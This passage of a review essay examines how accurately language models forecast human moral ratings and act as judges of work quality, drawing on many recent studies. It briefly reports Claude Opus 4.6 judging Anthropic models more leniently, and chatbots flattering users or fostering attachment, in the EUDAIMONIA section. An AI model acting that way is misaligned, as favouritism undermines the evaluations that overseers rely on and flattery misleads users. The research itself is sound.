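A predictor as good as six people could be very useful to a system that considers thousands of possible actions, because the system can't poll anyone about each one. A company deciding on a single product feature could easily ask more than six people. The comparison also makes the model look better than it is in one way, because a group's random errors shrink as more people join, whereas asking GPT-4.5 another hundred times would mostly produce the same mistakes.

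### The largest misses

Strimling and colleagues listed the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5's predictions were furthest from the human average, and checked how the other models did on them. Six of the ten are below. A minus sign means the model predicted too low a rating.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
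| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | +2.44 | +2.51 | −3.69 | +3.06 |

The researchers offer some explanations that they call speculative. People probably took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns and scripture, while three of the models seem to have interpreted it as being absorbed in a book during the service. Novels and films may have led the models to rate kissing in a cinema too favorably. Mumbling generally sounds bad, but it is the most considerate way to talk at the movies.

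Some of these errors occur because the model wrongly guesses how people will interpret a few ambiguous words. A planning system could avoid the church error by describing the action more fully, for example as reading aloud from a hymn book. Extra detail seems less likely to correct the predictions about kissing, since everyone presumably pictures much the same thing.

Across all 555 scenarios, each pair of models tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models still differed on some scenarios. GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend, where the other three were close to the average human rating, and GPT-5 rated reading in church too high rather than too low.

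A little of this correlation comes from noise in the human ratings. If the 40 people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually strict, every model would look too lenient on it. Given the standard errors and the size of the models' misses, this noise would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. Most of the correlation therefore seems to come from errors the models share, even though they come from three competing companies.

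Consulting a second model helps less when both models make the same errors. Averaging two equally accurate predictors would cut the root-mean-square error by 29% if their errors were independent, but by only 11% if their errors correlated at 0.60. A developer who uses one model to check another's forecasts will miss many cases where both are wrong.

In seven of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors, the average human rating was near the middle of the scale, between 4.0 and 5.4. The model predicted clear verdicts instead, about 7.4 or higher for six of these and 1.3 for the seventh. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but Matthew Grizzard's group had found something similar with moral scenarios.

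### Does a high correlation hide large errors?

The main criticism of the 0.95 result is *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, published by Grizzard and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. They tested two models, including text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 behind the original finding. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's, but they clearly differed in 52 of the 60 situations and tended to be too extreme. According to Ohio State University's summary, one model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

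In their 2026 paper, Dillion and colleagues replied that a detectable difference isn't necessarily important. Even the gap of 0.23 points between random halves of their own human sample was significantly larger than zero in all 1,000 splits. This is a fair warning about significance tests, but it doesn't refute Grizzard's result. An average of absolute gaps is always above zero unless the two sets of ratings are identical, so the test was almost certain to find a difference. If the researchers had compared the halves one situation at a time, with the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would have produced a difference in about three of 60 situations, far fewer than the 52 Grizzard found.

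A user could remove much of this error cheaply, however, with a straight-line correction fitted to a few dozen human ratings. Dillion and colleagues' figures for 72 of the scenarios from the 2023 study make it possible to work out how much:

| Model | Correlation with human averages | Mean squared error | Error after the best straight-line correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 1.56 | 0.53 or less |
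| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.53 or less |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Less than 0.53 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.53 or less |

The last column follows from a standard formula. The lowest mean squared error that a straight-line correction can reach is

(1 − r²) × variance of the human averages

All four models rated the same scenarios, so the variance is the same for each, and models with equal correlations have the same minimum error. Qwen's error was 0.53 without any correction, so the minimum for a correlation of 0.97 can't be higher than that. Correction would remove at least about two thirds of GPT-3.5's squared error and at least 40% of GPT-5's. These figures are approximate because the published correlations have only two decimal places, and they assume that a correction fitted to some scenarios works equally well on others.

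The models in that comparison were asked for their own verdicts, so post-training may account for some of the exaggeration. Strimling and colleagues' models were asked to predict an average and still made some very exaggerated predictions, so a better prompt probably wouldn't remove all of the exaggeration.

The clumping occurs partly because an average of many ratings usually has a decimal value, while a model giving a single answer tends to choose a round number. More precise answers would improve accuracy a little. When Strimling and colleagues rounded GPT-4.5's forecasts to whole numbers, its average error grew from 0.68 to 0.75 points and R² fell from 0.89 to 0.88.

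But asking for decimals doesn't guarantee finer distinctions. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts clustered around a few values, including 1.25, 2.35 and 7.85, even though the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. Rounding can only merge situations that are already close together, but according to Ohio State's summary, the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. If a model gives two actions the same score for the wrong reasons, neither a new format nor a linear correction can separate them.

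### Newer models

Across all 144 scenarios, half of them reworded versions of the originals, mean squared error fell from 1.92 for GPT-3.5 to 1.00 for GPT-5. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B also did not tend to rate scenarios higher or lower than people did overall. Dillion and colleagues suggest that newer generations may capture human moral judgment better than the models Grizzard tested.

A model that exaggerates can pass that test, because ratings that are too low for bad actions cancel out ratings that are too high for good ones. This probably happened with GPT-5. On the 72 original scenarios, it had the highest correlation of the four models and its average rating was almost identical to people's, but its squared error was 0.90, compared with 0.53 for Qwen. If neither the ordering nor the average explains GPT-5's larger error, it must have spread its ratings over the wrong range,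 which, given the earlier findings, was most likely too wide.

Research on the Moral Machine gives some idea of what larger models might fix. In these dilemmas, a self-driving car has to harm one group of people or another. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, measured nine preferences, such as sparing more people rather than fewer and pedestrians rather than passengers, and compared the models' preferences with human ones. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how the distance from human preferences changes with size across 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion parameters to a trillion:

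distance ∝ size^−0.10

By this formula, a model ten times as large is about 21% closer to human preferences, and halving the distance takes roughly a thousandfold increase in size. The formula explains about half of the variation between models, so other differences in how companies build them must also matter a good deal.

The newest model in Strimling's and Dillion's tests is GPT-5, from August 2025, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) covers slightly newer ones and reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority's moral labels 88 to 89% of the time, though often for different reasons. Agreement among the human annotators was also about 88%. A model can match these labels and still exaggerate, because a mildly bad action and a terrible one may both count as wrong. Newer models don't always predict averages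 more accurately, since GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5 in Strimling's test.

### Questions on which people disagree

A model's accuracy can depend more on the subject of the questions than on the model's age. Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4.1 forecast the average American answers to 36 survey questions about family and gender roles. Its forecasts correlated with the actual averages at 0.69, compared with 0.93 or more for every model on the moral scenarios.

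The forecasts typically missed by only half a point (a mean squared error of 0.25) on answer scales such as one from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". But the average answers were also close together. The formula for the straight-line correction implies that their standard deviation was at most about 0.7 points, so misses of half a point were enough to put many of them in the wrong order. A system choosing between two policies that divide the public would face the same difficulty.

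Models also tend to make larger errors on moral scenarios that people disagree about more. Dillion and colleagues pooled their scenarios with 60 from another study, some of them quite confusing. After controlling for how confusing people found each scenario, they found that the models missed the average human rating by about 0.7 points more for each extra point in the standard deviation of the human ratings.

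The average is a poor target for divisive actions. A rating of 4.5 on Strimling's scale could mean that everyone is lukewarm or that half of the public is appalled. The standard errors suggest that some of the 555 scenarios were very divisive. In the most extreme case, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, roughly what you would get if half of the raters answered 1 and the other half 8. Drexler wanted his oracle to distinguish such a split from broad agreement, which requires forecasting the full distribution of opinion.

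Many researchers have tried to forecast the distribution of people's ratings by asking a model for its own rating hundreds of times and treating the answers as a population. This works badly because the model keeps giving similar answers. When Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-5 500 times per scenario, about 54% of the simulated raters would have had to change their rating for the distribution to match the human one. When they instead asked GPT-5 directly what share of people would choose each of the nine ratings, the figure fell to 27%. They also asked it separately how widely people's ratings would vary. Its estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones at 0.53, so it would still have misjudged how divisive many scenarios were.

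## How well do models predict judgments of quality?

People approve or disapprove of work as well as actions. A reader may find a summary useful or misleading, and a programmer may accept or reject a colleague's code. Developers often get such verdicts from a preference model or a model judge. A model judge is a general language model that they prompt to grade or compare work. Model judges became popular after Zheng and colleagues (2023) published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. When people and GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

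Researchers have since tested newer models on more kinds of work and with different groups of raters. The models match people's judgments well in some of these tests and hardly at all in others. Several of the studies also show that common ways of comparing models with people make the models look like better judges than they are.

### Which answer will people choose?

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two preference models on votes from Chatbot Arena. One was a 32-billion-parameter model that the company running the site had trained on more than five million human choices. The other was a public 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family (Liu and colleagues, 2025). The test left out ties, so guessing would be right about half the time.

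| Kind of question | Votes | Arena's own model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

With so few votes, each percentage has a margin of error of four to eight points. The lead for mathematics is still too large to be due to chance. Voters probably agree more often when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

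The public model predicted about 62% of all 891 votes correctly, well below the 70.6% and 77.3% that Liu and colleagues reported for similar models on earlier Chatbot Arena votes. Newer chatbots' answers may be harder to tell apart, or the voters and their questions may have changed. Arena's model probably also benefits from training on the site's own votes.

Researchers would need several people's votes on the same pair of answers to find the human ceiling, and Li and colleagues don't report any. If voters split 75 to 25 on every pair, the ceiling would be 75%, and Arena's model, which scores 74% on everyday questions, would almost reach it. If they split 90 to 10, the model would be far below the ceiling. But the ceiling can't be much lower than the better model's score, so the public model must fall short of it by at least about 6 to 17 points, depending on the kind of question.

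A few points of accuracy can make a big difference when a model's predictions are used to compare chatbots. Li and colleagues ranked 18 chatbots by each preference model's scores and compared the results with Arena's public rankings. On expert questions outside coding and mathematics, the rank correlation was 0.87 for Arena's model and 0.25 for the public model, although their accuracy on individual votes differed by only six points. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 300 questions, so the public model's errors probably favour some chatbots consistently.

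### Comparing a judge with a person

When several people rate the same work, researchers can compare how closely a model agrees with them to how closely they agree with one another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. The five models used as judges included GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. One rubric, task quality, measured whether an answer met requirements that a rater could check. The others covered whether the answer's language was acceptable and whether it contained made-up information.

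| | Task quality | Acceptable language | Made-up information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Correlation between a judge and a person | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| Judge's score as a share of the person's | 88% | 58% | 66% |
| Highest possible correlation with one person | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judge's score as a share of the highest possible | 61% | 35% | 40% |

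The last two rows come from the standard formula, which sets the ceiling at the square root of the correlation between two people. A typical judge predicts a person's rating of task quality almost as well as another person does, but both predict it poorly.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the second and third rubrics as subjective. "Subjective" is an odd word for made-up information, which can often be checked, but the raters did agree less about made-up information than about task quality.

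The judges would have seemed superhuman on task quality if the researchers had compared them with the average of the three people's ratings, as many studies do. An average contains less noise. With k raters whose ratings correlate with one another at ρ, comparing the judge with their average increases its correlation by a factor of

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For three raters and ρ = 0.474, the factor is 1.24, which raises the judge's correlation from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the correlation of 0.474 between two people, even though the judge's ratings haven't changed. To make the comparison fair, the researchers held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. On task quality, the best of the five judges still did slightly better than the held-out person. On the other two rubrics, every judge did worse.

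It would be tempting to trust the judges when they agree with one another. On acceptable language, two judges' ratings correlated at 0.356, almost exactly the same as two people's, but a judge's and a person's correlated at only 0.207. As with the forecasts of everyday manners, averaging would leave the errors that the models share. The usual correction for noise gives an idea of how far this could go:

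0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58

The estimated correlation between the average of infinitely many model judges and the average of infinitely many people is 0.67 for made-up information and 0.83 for task quality. A panel of judges should therefore do better than one judge, but adding more judges would never bring the correlation to 1.

### The same work, different raters

Narayanan found that the choice of human raters can matter even more than the rubric. On news summaries from the SummEval collection, the largest judge's ratings correlated with those of experts at between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on whether the summaries were rated for coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance. Its ratings correlated with those of crowdworkers at between 0.03 and 0.07.

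Noisy ratings would be a natural explanation, and there is a standard way to test it. Dividing a correlation by its ceiling estimates what it would be if the human ratings contained no noise. For coherence, the ceiling was 0.89 for the average of the three experts and 0.91 for the average of the five crowdworkers:

| | Correlation with the judge | After correcting for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.568 | 0.64 |
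| Crowdworkers | 0.030 | 0.03 |

The correction hardly changes the crowdworkers' result because their average contains little noise. Another five crowdworkers would probably give much the same ratings. That consistency shows that they were responding to something real in the summaries, but not that the experts were responding to the same thing. Similarly, precise measurements of the heights of some boxes might be unrelated to precise measurements of their widths.

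The groups also followed different procedures. The experts rated each summary twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. The crowdworkers rated each summary once, without seeing anyone else's scores. According to SummEval figures cited by Narayanan, a measure of agreement among the experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Some of the experts' consistency may therefore come from the procedure, but nobody knows how much of the gap between the groups it explains.

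Which group an approval predictor should match depends on whose approval its user wants. A publisher could use this judge, with some caution, to choose summaries its editors will accept. But it would learn almost nothing from the judge about how to please people like these crowdworkers, and would learn no more by asking the experts.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

An overall score can also hide large differences between work that people agree about and work that divides them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sorted three collections of ratings by how much the raters agreed. The collections covered summaries of computer code, the readability of code, and commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing their changes. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but gives less weight to small disagreements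 than to large ones.

Six people rated 400 commit messages for how well each explained the reason for a change. GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.75, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.69. As in the Indian-language study, this comparison favored the model, because a median is easier to match than one person's ratings. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.78, higher than GPT-4's.

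The model's lead over people seemed much larger on the half of the messages that the raters disputed most, at 0.63 to 0.40. With the fairer comparison, people scored 0.57, and the remaining difference could have been chance.

Even the fairer comparison seemed to favour the model on disputed code summaries. Three people had rated how adequately each summary described the code. On the few summaries that all three rated differently, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while people's agreement was close to zero.

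He and his colleagues then treated one of the human raters as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. This human judge beat the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat them by only 0.26 and 0.30. When researchers select work because two people disagree about it, those two are guaranteed to score badly, and almost anyone else will look good by comparison. A model's apparent advantage over people on hard cases can therefore come entirely from this selection.

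At the other end of the range, selection makes people look too good, because human agreement is perfect by definition on messages that everyone rated the same. So the researchers also had five of the raters sort the commit messages and tested the sixth. On the clearest messages, the held-out raters scored 0.93 for judging what had changed and 0.76 for judging why. GPT-4 still did significantly worse, so its errors are not confined to cases where people disagree.

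He and colleagues also tested three models from 2026 with the prompts from the original studies. The table compares them with a held-out person and with the best judge from each original study, which was GPT-4 for commit messages, GPT-4-turbo for summaries and Mistral Large for readability.

| Work and criterion | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
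| Commit message: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Java summary: adequacy | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java summary: conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Java summary: fluency | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The newer models are far better than GPT-4 at programming, but they were not consistently better at predicting how these raters judged writing about code. The results for Python summaries were similarly mixed. Two systems that combine ratings from several AI agents scored 0.52 and 0.46 on readability, about as well as a person, but did worse than GPT-4 at judging the reasons in commit messages.

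The original researchers chose prompts that suited the older models, so better prompts might help the new ones. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently too strict, so correcting the scores with a few human ratings might remove some of the shortfall, as with the exaggerated moral ratings.

### What a detailed rubric can do

In *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another. The paper measures how often chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have had human experiences. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether a response broke one specific rule. Six people answered the same yes-or-no question about 90 responses, with two people for each. The model agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). With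 only 90 responses, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

In a second check, with 20 responses for each of nine rules, the judge agreed with people 82.2% of the time, and people agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. The results varied a lot between rules. The judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other on made-up personal details (97.5% versus 95%), but less often on flattery (70% versus 90%). A rater can usually tell from the text whether a chatbot claims to own a dog, but to identify flattery, the rater has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved.

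The good overall result depended on the researchers revising their rubrics until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. Other models did less well with the same wording in the second check, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.7%. On tactics that keep users talking, GPT-5.4 agreed with people only 57.5% of the time, while people agreed with each other 95% of the time. A developer with a clear rule and some human labels can probably get a similarly good result on another task, but would have to repeat the check after switching judges.

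### Biases that belong to the judge

Since MT-Bench, researchers have worried especially that a model judge may be biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers written in its own style.

Order is the easiest of these to test. The developer shows the judge the same two answers twice, swapping them the second time, and counts how often the verdict changes. When it changes, exactly one of the two verdicts matches the human choice, so the judge is right half the time on those pairs. For example, if swapping changes the verdict on 20% of pairs and the judge is right about 75% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 70% (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5). The size of the effect depends on the model, the prompt and how similar the answers are, so measurements of GPT-4 from 2023 are a poor guide to today's judges. Developers can cancel out a fixed preference for one position by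 averaging the scores from both orders, which requires twice as many judgments.

A preference for the judge's own style is harder to isolate, because a judge might rate its own company's models highly for good reasons. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the same responses from 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer violations than GPT-5.4 did in every model's responses, but the difference was 5.6 points larger for models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude was 4.3 points more lenient towards Anthropic's models than towards others.

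Most of this probably wasn't favouritism, because Claude treated other companies' models with low violation rates in much the same way. After allowing for that, Claude and GPT-5.4 still differed by about four points on the Claude Opus models. The comparison can't show whether Claude was too lenient or GPT-5.4 too harsh. The three judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96. However, they were judging compliance with specific rules, and a judge might favour its own style more when asked simply which answer is better.

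### Biases that people share

Length is different because people like long answers too. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people then compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which answer. In 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

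A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information or because a better chatbot wrote it, so not all of the preference for longer answers is bias. The researchers estimated the effect of length after adjusting for the chatbots' ratings and for formatting. Their figures imply that if two chatbots are equally good, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 54% of the time, though this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a second round of voting with retrained chatbots, the figure was about 60%. Bulleted and numbered lists had a similar effect, at 57% and 56%.

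An approval predictor should reproduce any preference people have for longer answers, whatever its cause, because it is meant to forecast what people will choose. A model used to judge accuracy or usefulness should instead ignore length that adds nothing. For a predictor, the relevant bias is the difference between what the model favours and what people favour.

Shared preferences may also explain some of the good results for model judges. WildBench and Arena-Hard are two tests in which a model judge grades chat answers. In RSI Arena, they ranked ten chatbots much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.85. But ranking the chatbots by the length of their typical answer would have given a correlation of 0.78, so the tests may have done well partly because their judges and the human voters both favored longer answers.

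### When people and judges want different things

In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared people's preferences with those of newer AI judges. Users of their site submit their own data and a question, receive reports from two AI models, and vote for one without knowing which model wrote it. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each judged 500 of these pairs and agreed with the user's vote 66 or 67% of the time. Model rankings based on the judges' choices had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the human ranking.

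| How often each chose the report with | Users | Average judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 points |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 points |
| A shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 points |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 points |
| More use of software tools | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 points |

The judges favored long text slightly less than users did, choosing the report with more words 2.9 points less often. The users don't seem to have cared about length itself, either. Across all 2,038 votes on the site, the report with more words won 68% of the time, but word count no longer helped to predict the winner after the researchers adjusted for the competing models, the number of figures and tables, the running time and several other features. Reports with more figures and tables were still more likely to win after the adjustment.

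Judges and users disagreed most on 37 pairs where, according to the judges, one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Two judges each chose the more correct report 29 times, and the third chose it 25 times. Users chose it only 15 times. In one pair, the user preferred the report with better charts, while two judges preferred the other because it didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two things were the same.

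This is weak evidence that the judges were right and the users wrong. The judges decided which report was more correct, and with only 37 pairs, the users' true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 56%. The users also knew what they needed the analysis for. But if the judges were right about correctness, a model that predicted the users' votes perfectly would often have recommended the less correct report.

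The 66 to 67% agreement may also understate how well these models can predict approval, because Sun and colleagues asked the models for their own verdicts rather than for predictions of people's verdicts. If the prompt had asked for a prediction and described what the user wanted the report for, the same models might have taken into account that people like charts.

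## Do the matches carry over to new cases, and do they rest on the same reasons?

Most of the moral scenarios in these tests come from published papers, which often include the human ratings. A language model may have read them during training, so a close match with people could partly reflect recall. Recall would not help a planning system, which needs to predict whether people will approve of actions that nobody has described before.

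In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that 66 of the 69 papers they surveyed used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have trained on. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models agreed perfectly with one another on the easy scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning. Many of the scenarios were trolley problems and other standard examples from textbooks and blogs, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had memorised their answers or worked them out.

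A model could also match people's ratings without having memorised them, by reacting mainly to particular words. Sentences containing "rescued" and "kitten" usually describe something people approve of, so such a model would match people on most ordinary scenarios. It would go wrong when the same words described an act that people judged differently.

### Changing a few words

Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested for this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, from August 2025. They took 30 of the scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had reached its correlation of 0.95 and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so that the scenario described a different act. For example, someone who had cut off an elder's beard to shame him now did it to shave him. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 to 4, and four models rated both.

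| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

People's ratings of the original acts correlated with their ratings of the reworded ones at 0.54. A predictor could therefore have scored 0.54 by ignoring the changes and repeating people's ratings of the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better. Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur scored slightly higher, but even their ratings of the reworded acts correlated more strongly with people's ratings of the originals (0.82 and 0.85) than with people's ratings of the reworded acts.

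GPT-4o-mini kept all 30 acts on the same side of neutral, while people moved eight of them across. These are five of the eight:

| Change in the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray *cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
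| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its *owner* → *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Paying off debts before buying *things for oneself* → *food for one's children* | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

Dillion and colleagues object that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense. In one, someone closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and in another, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. A poor match on sentences like these may not matter much. But the five changes in the table are clear, and GPT-4o-mini's answers barely changed for four of them.

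The fall in correlation somewhat exaggerates the problem. People's average rating of every original act was about two points or more from neutral, so a model could reach a correlation of nearly 1 just by telling good acts from bad ones. After the rewording, 28 of the 30 averages were within two points of neutral, which made them harder to put in the right order. The size of the errors is better evidence. In the ratings Schröder and colleagues published, GPT-4o-mini missed the human average by 0.9 points on the original acts and by 2.8 on the reworded ones.

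With only 30 scenarios, a correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.81. Only the correlations for Llama and Centaur remained statistically significant after the rewording, but the experiment is too small to show that these two models were really better than GPT-4o-mini.

### New scenarios and new ratings

Dillion and colleagues ran a larger test with clearer scenarios and newer models. They rewrote 72 of the original scenarios, changing how much the act helped or harmed someone, how vulnerable that person was, or whether the act was intentional. The models are unlikely to have seen the new versions in training, and the 727 American participants rated them specifically for this study. The published errors for the originals and for all 144 scenarios together imply the errors for the rewritten half:

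| Model | Mean squared error, original | Mean squared error, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.56 | 2.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The two newer models did almost as well on the new scenarios as on the published ones, so memorised ratings can't explain most of their success. Even GPT-3.5 was off by only about a point and a half on the rewritten scenarios. But this was an easier test than Schröder's, because harm, vulnerability and intention are the features models pick up most easily, and nobody chose the new wording to mislead them.

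The survey of family values that Dillion and colleagues used came out in August 2025, after the developers had finished training GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. These two models' forecasts matched the survey answers much less closely than other models' ratings of the moral scenarios matched people's ratings. Unfamiliar data can't fully explain the weaker match, since earlier rounds of the survey had asked many of the same questions. The forecasts may have been worse simply because the average answers were so close together.

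Drexler wanted people to look for cases that would fool the model. Schröder's rewordings come fairly close to that, as does a 2022 study by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman. According to *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 study showed that models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets made basic moral errors that people rarely make. Albrecht's group could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally important.

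Neither study was the open, continuing contest that Drexler had in mind. A set of cases picked for being difficult also can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. To measure that, developers need new human ratings of scenarios drawn from the work the system will do.

### Changing only the labels

A good predictor should give the same answer when a change to a question doesn't affect its meaning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this on the Moral Machine's choices between two groups of possible crash victims.

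A replication of an earlier experiment revealed a flaw in the original data. When the groups differed in size, "Case 1" saved more lives about three times out of four, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to favor saving more lives. Llama-2-7B's apparent preferences closely followed such imbalances.

After balancing the data, Oh and Demberg gave four open models the same dilemmas in 16 formats. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four, and between 36% and 53% of the answers from the others. Only 12.6% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers were the same in all 16 formats. That figure is low partly because a single change in any format counts against an answer, and a typical format changed about a fifth of them. The researchers also let the models answer with some randomness, so a few answers would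 probably have changed if they had repeated the question in the same format.

The answers were least stable where the model had no firm preference. Swapping the order of the two cases changed 4% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers when the choice was between people and pets, 16% when it was between more and fewer people, and 76% when the groups differed only in sex. Accuracy stayed high across the formats in a separate check where the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them.

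A developer can use this instability as a warning. If the system puts the same question to the model in several formats and the forecast changes, the model probably has no stable answer for the case, and the system could stop and ask a person. The check takes only a few extra queries and doesn't rely on the model's poorly calibrated estimates of its own error. It wouldn't catch mistakes like GPT-4o-mini's rating of rightfully convicted prisoners, though, because that rating hardly varied when the researchers asked for it ten times.

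### Does it help to train on human behaviour?

Centaur learned from people's choices in psychology experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) recounts that Centaur predicted people's choices better than plain Llama and existing cognitive models did, including on tasks outside its training data. But it did no better than Llama on Schröder's reworded scenarios. Its training data covered tasks such as choosing between gambles with unknown odds and remembering sequences, so what it learned may be of little use for moral judgments.

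Critics also dispute what Centaur's successes mean. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". This should worry psychologists who want to explain behaviour, but someone who only needs a forecast can accept a model that works nothing like a mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the more practical concern that Centaur may have learned the peculiarities of its dataset, which would make its forecasts less reliable elsewhere.

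In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), the philosophers Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues make a more general argument against relying on such models. As Schröder and colleagues summarise it, researchers could never be sure that a model would match people in a new experiment, so they would have to collect human data to check, and could then use those data instead of the model.

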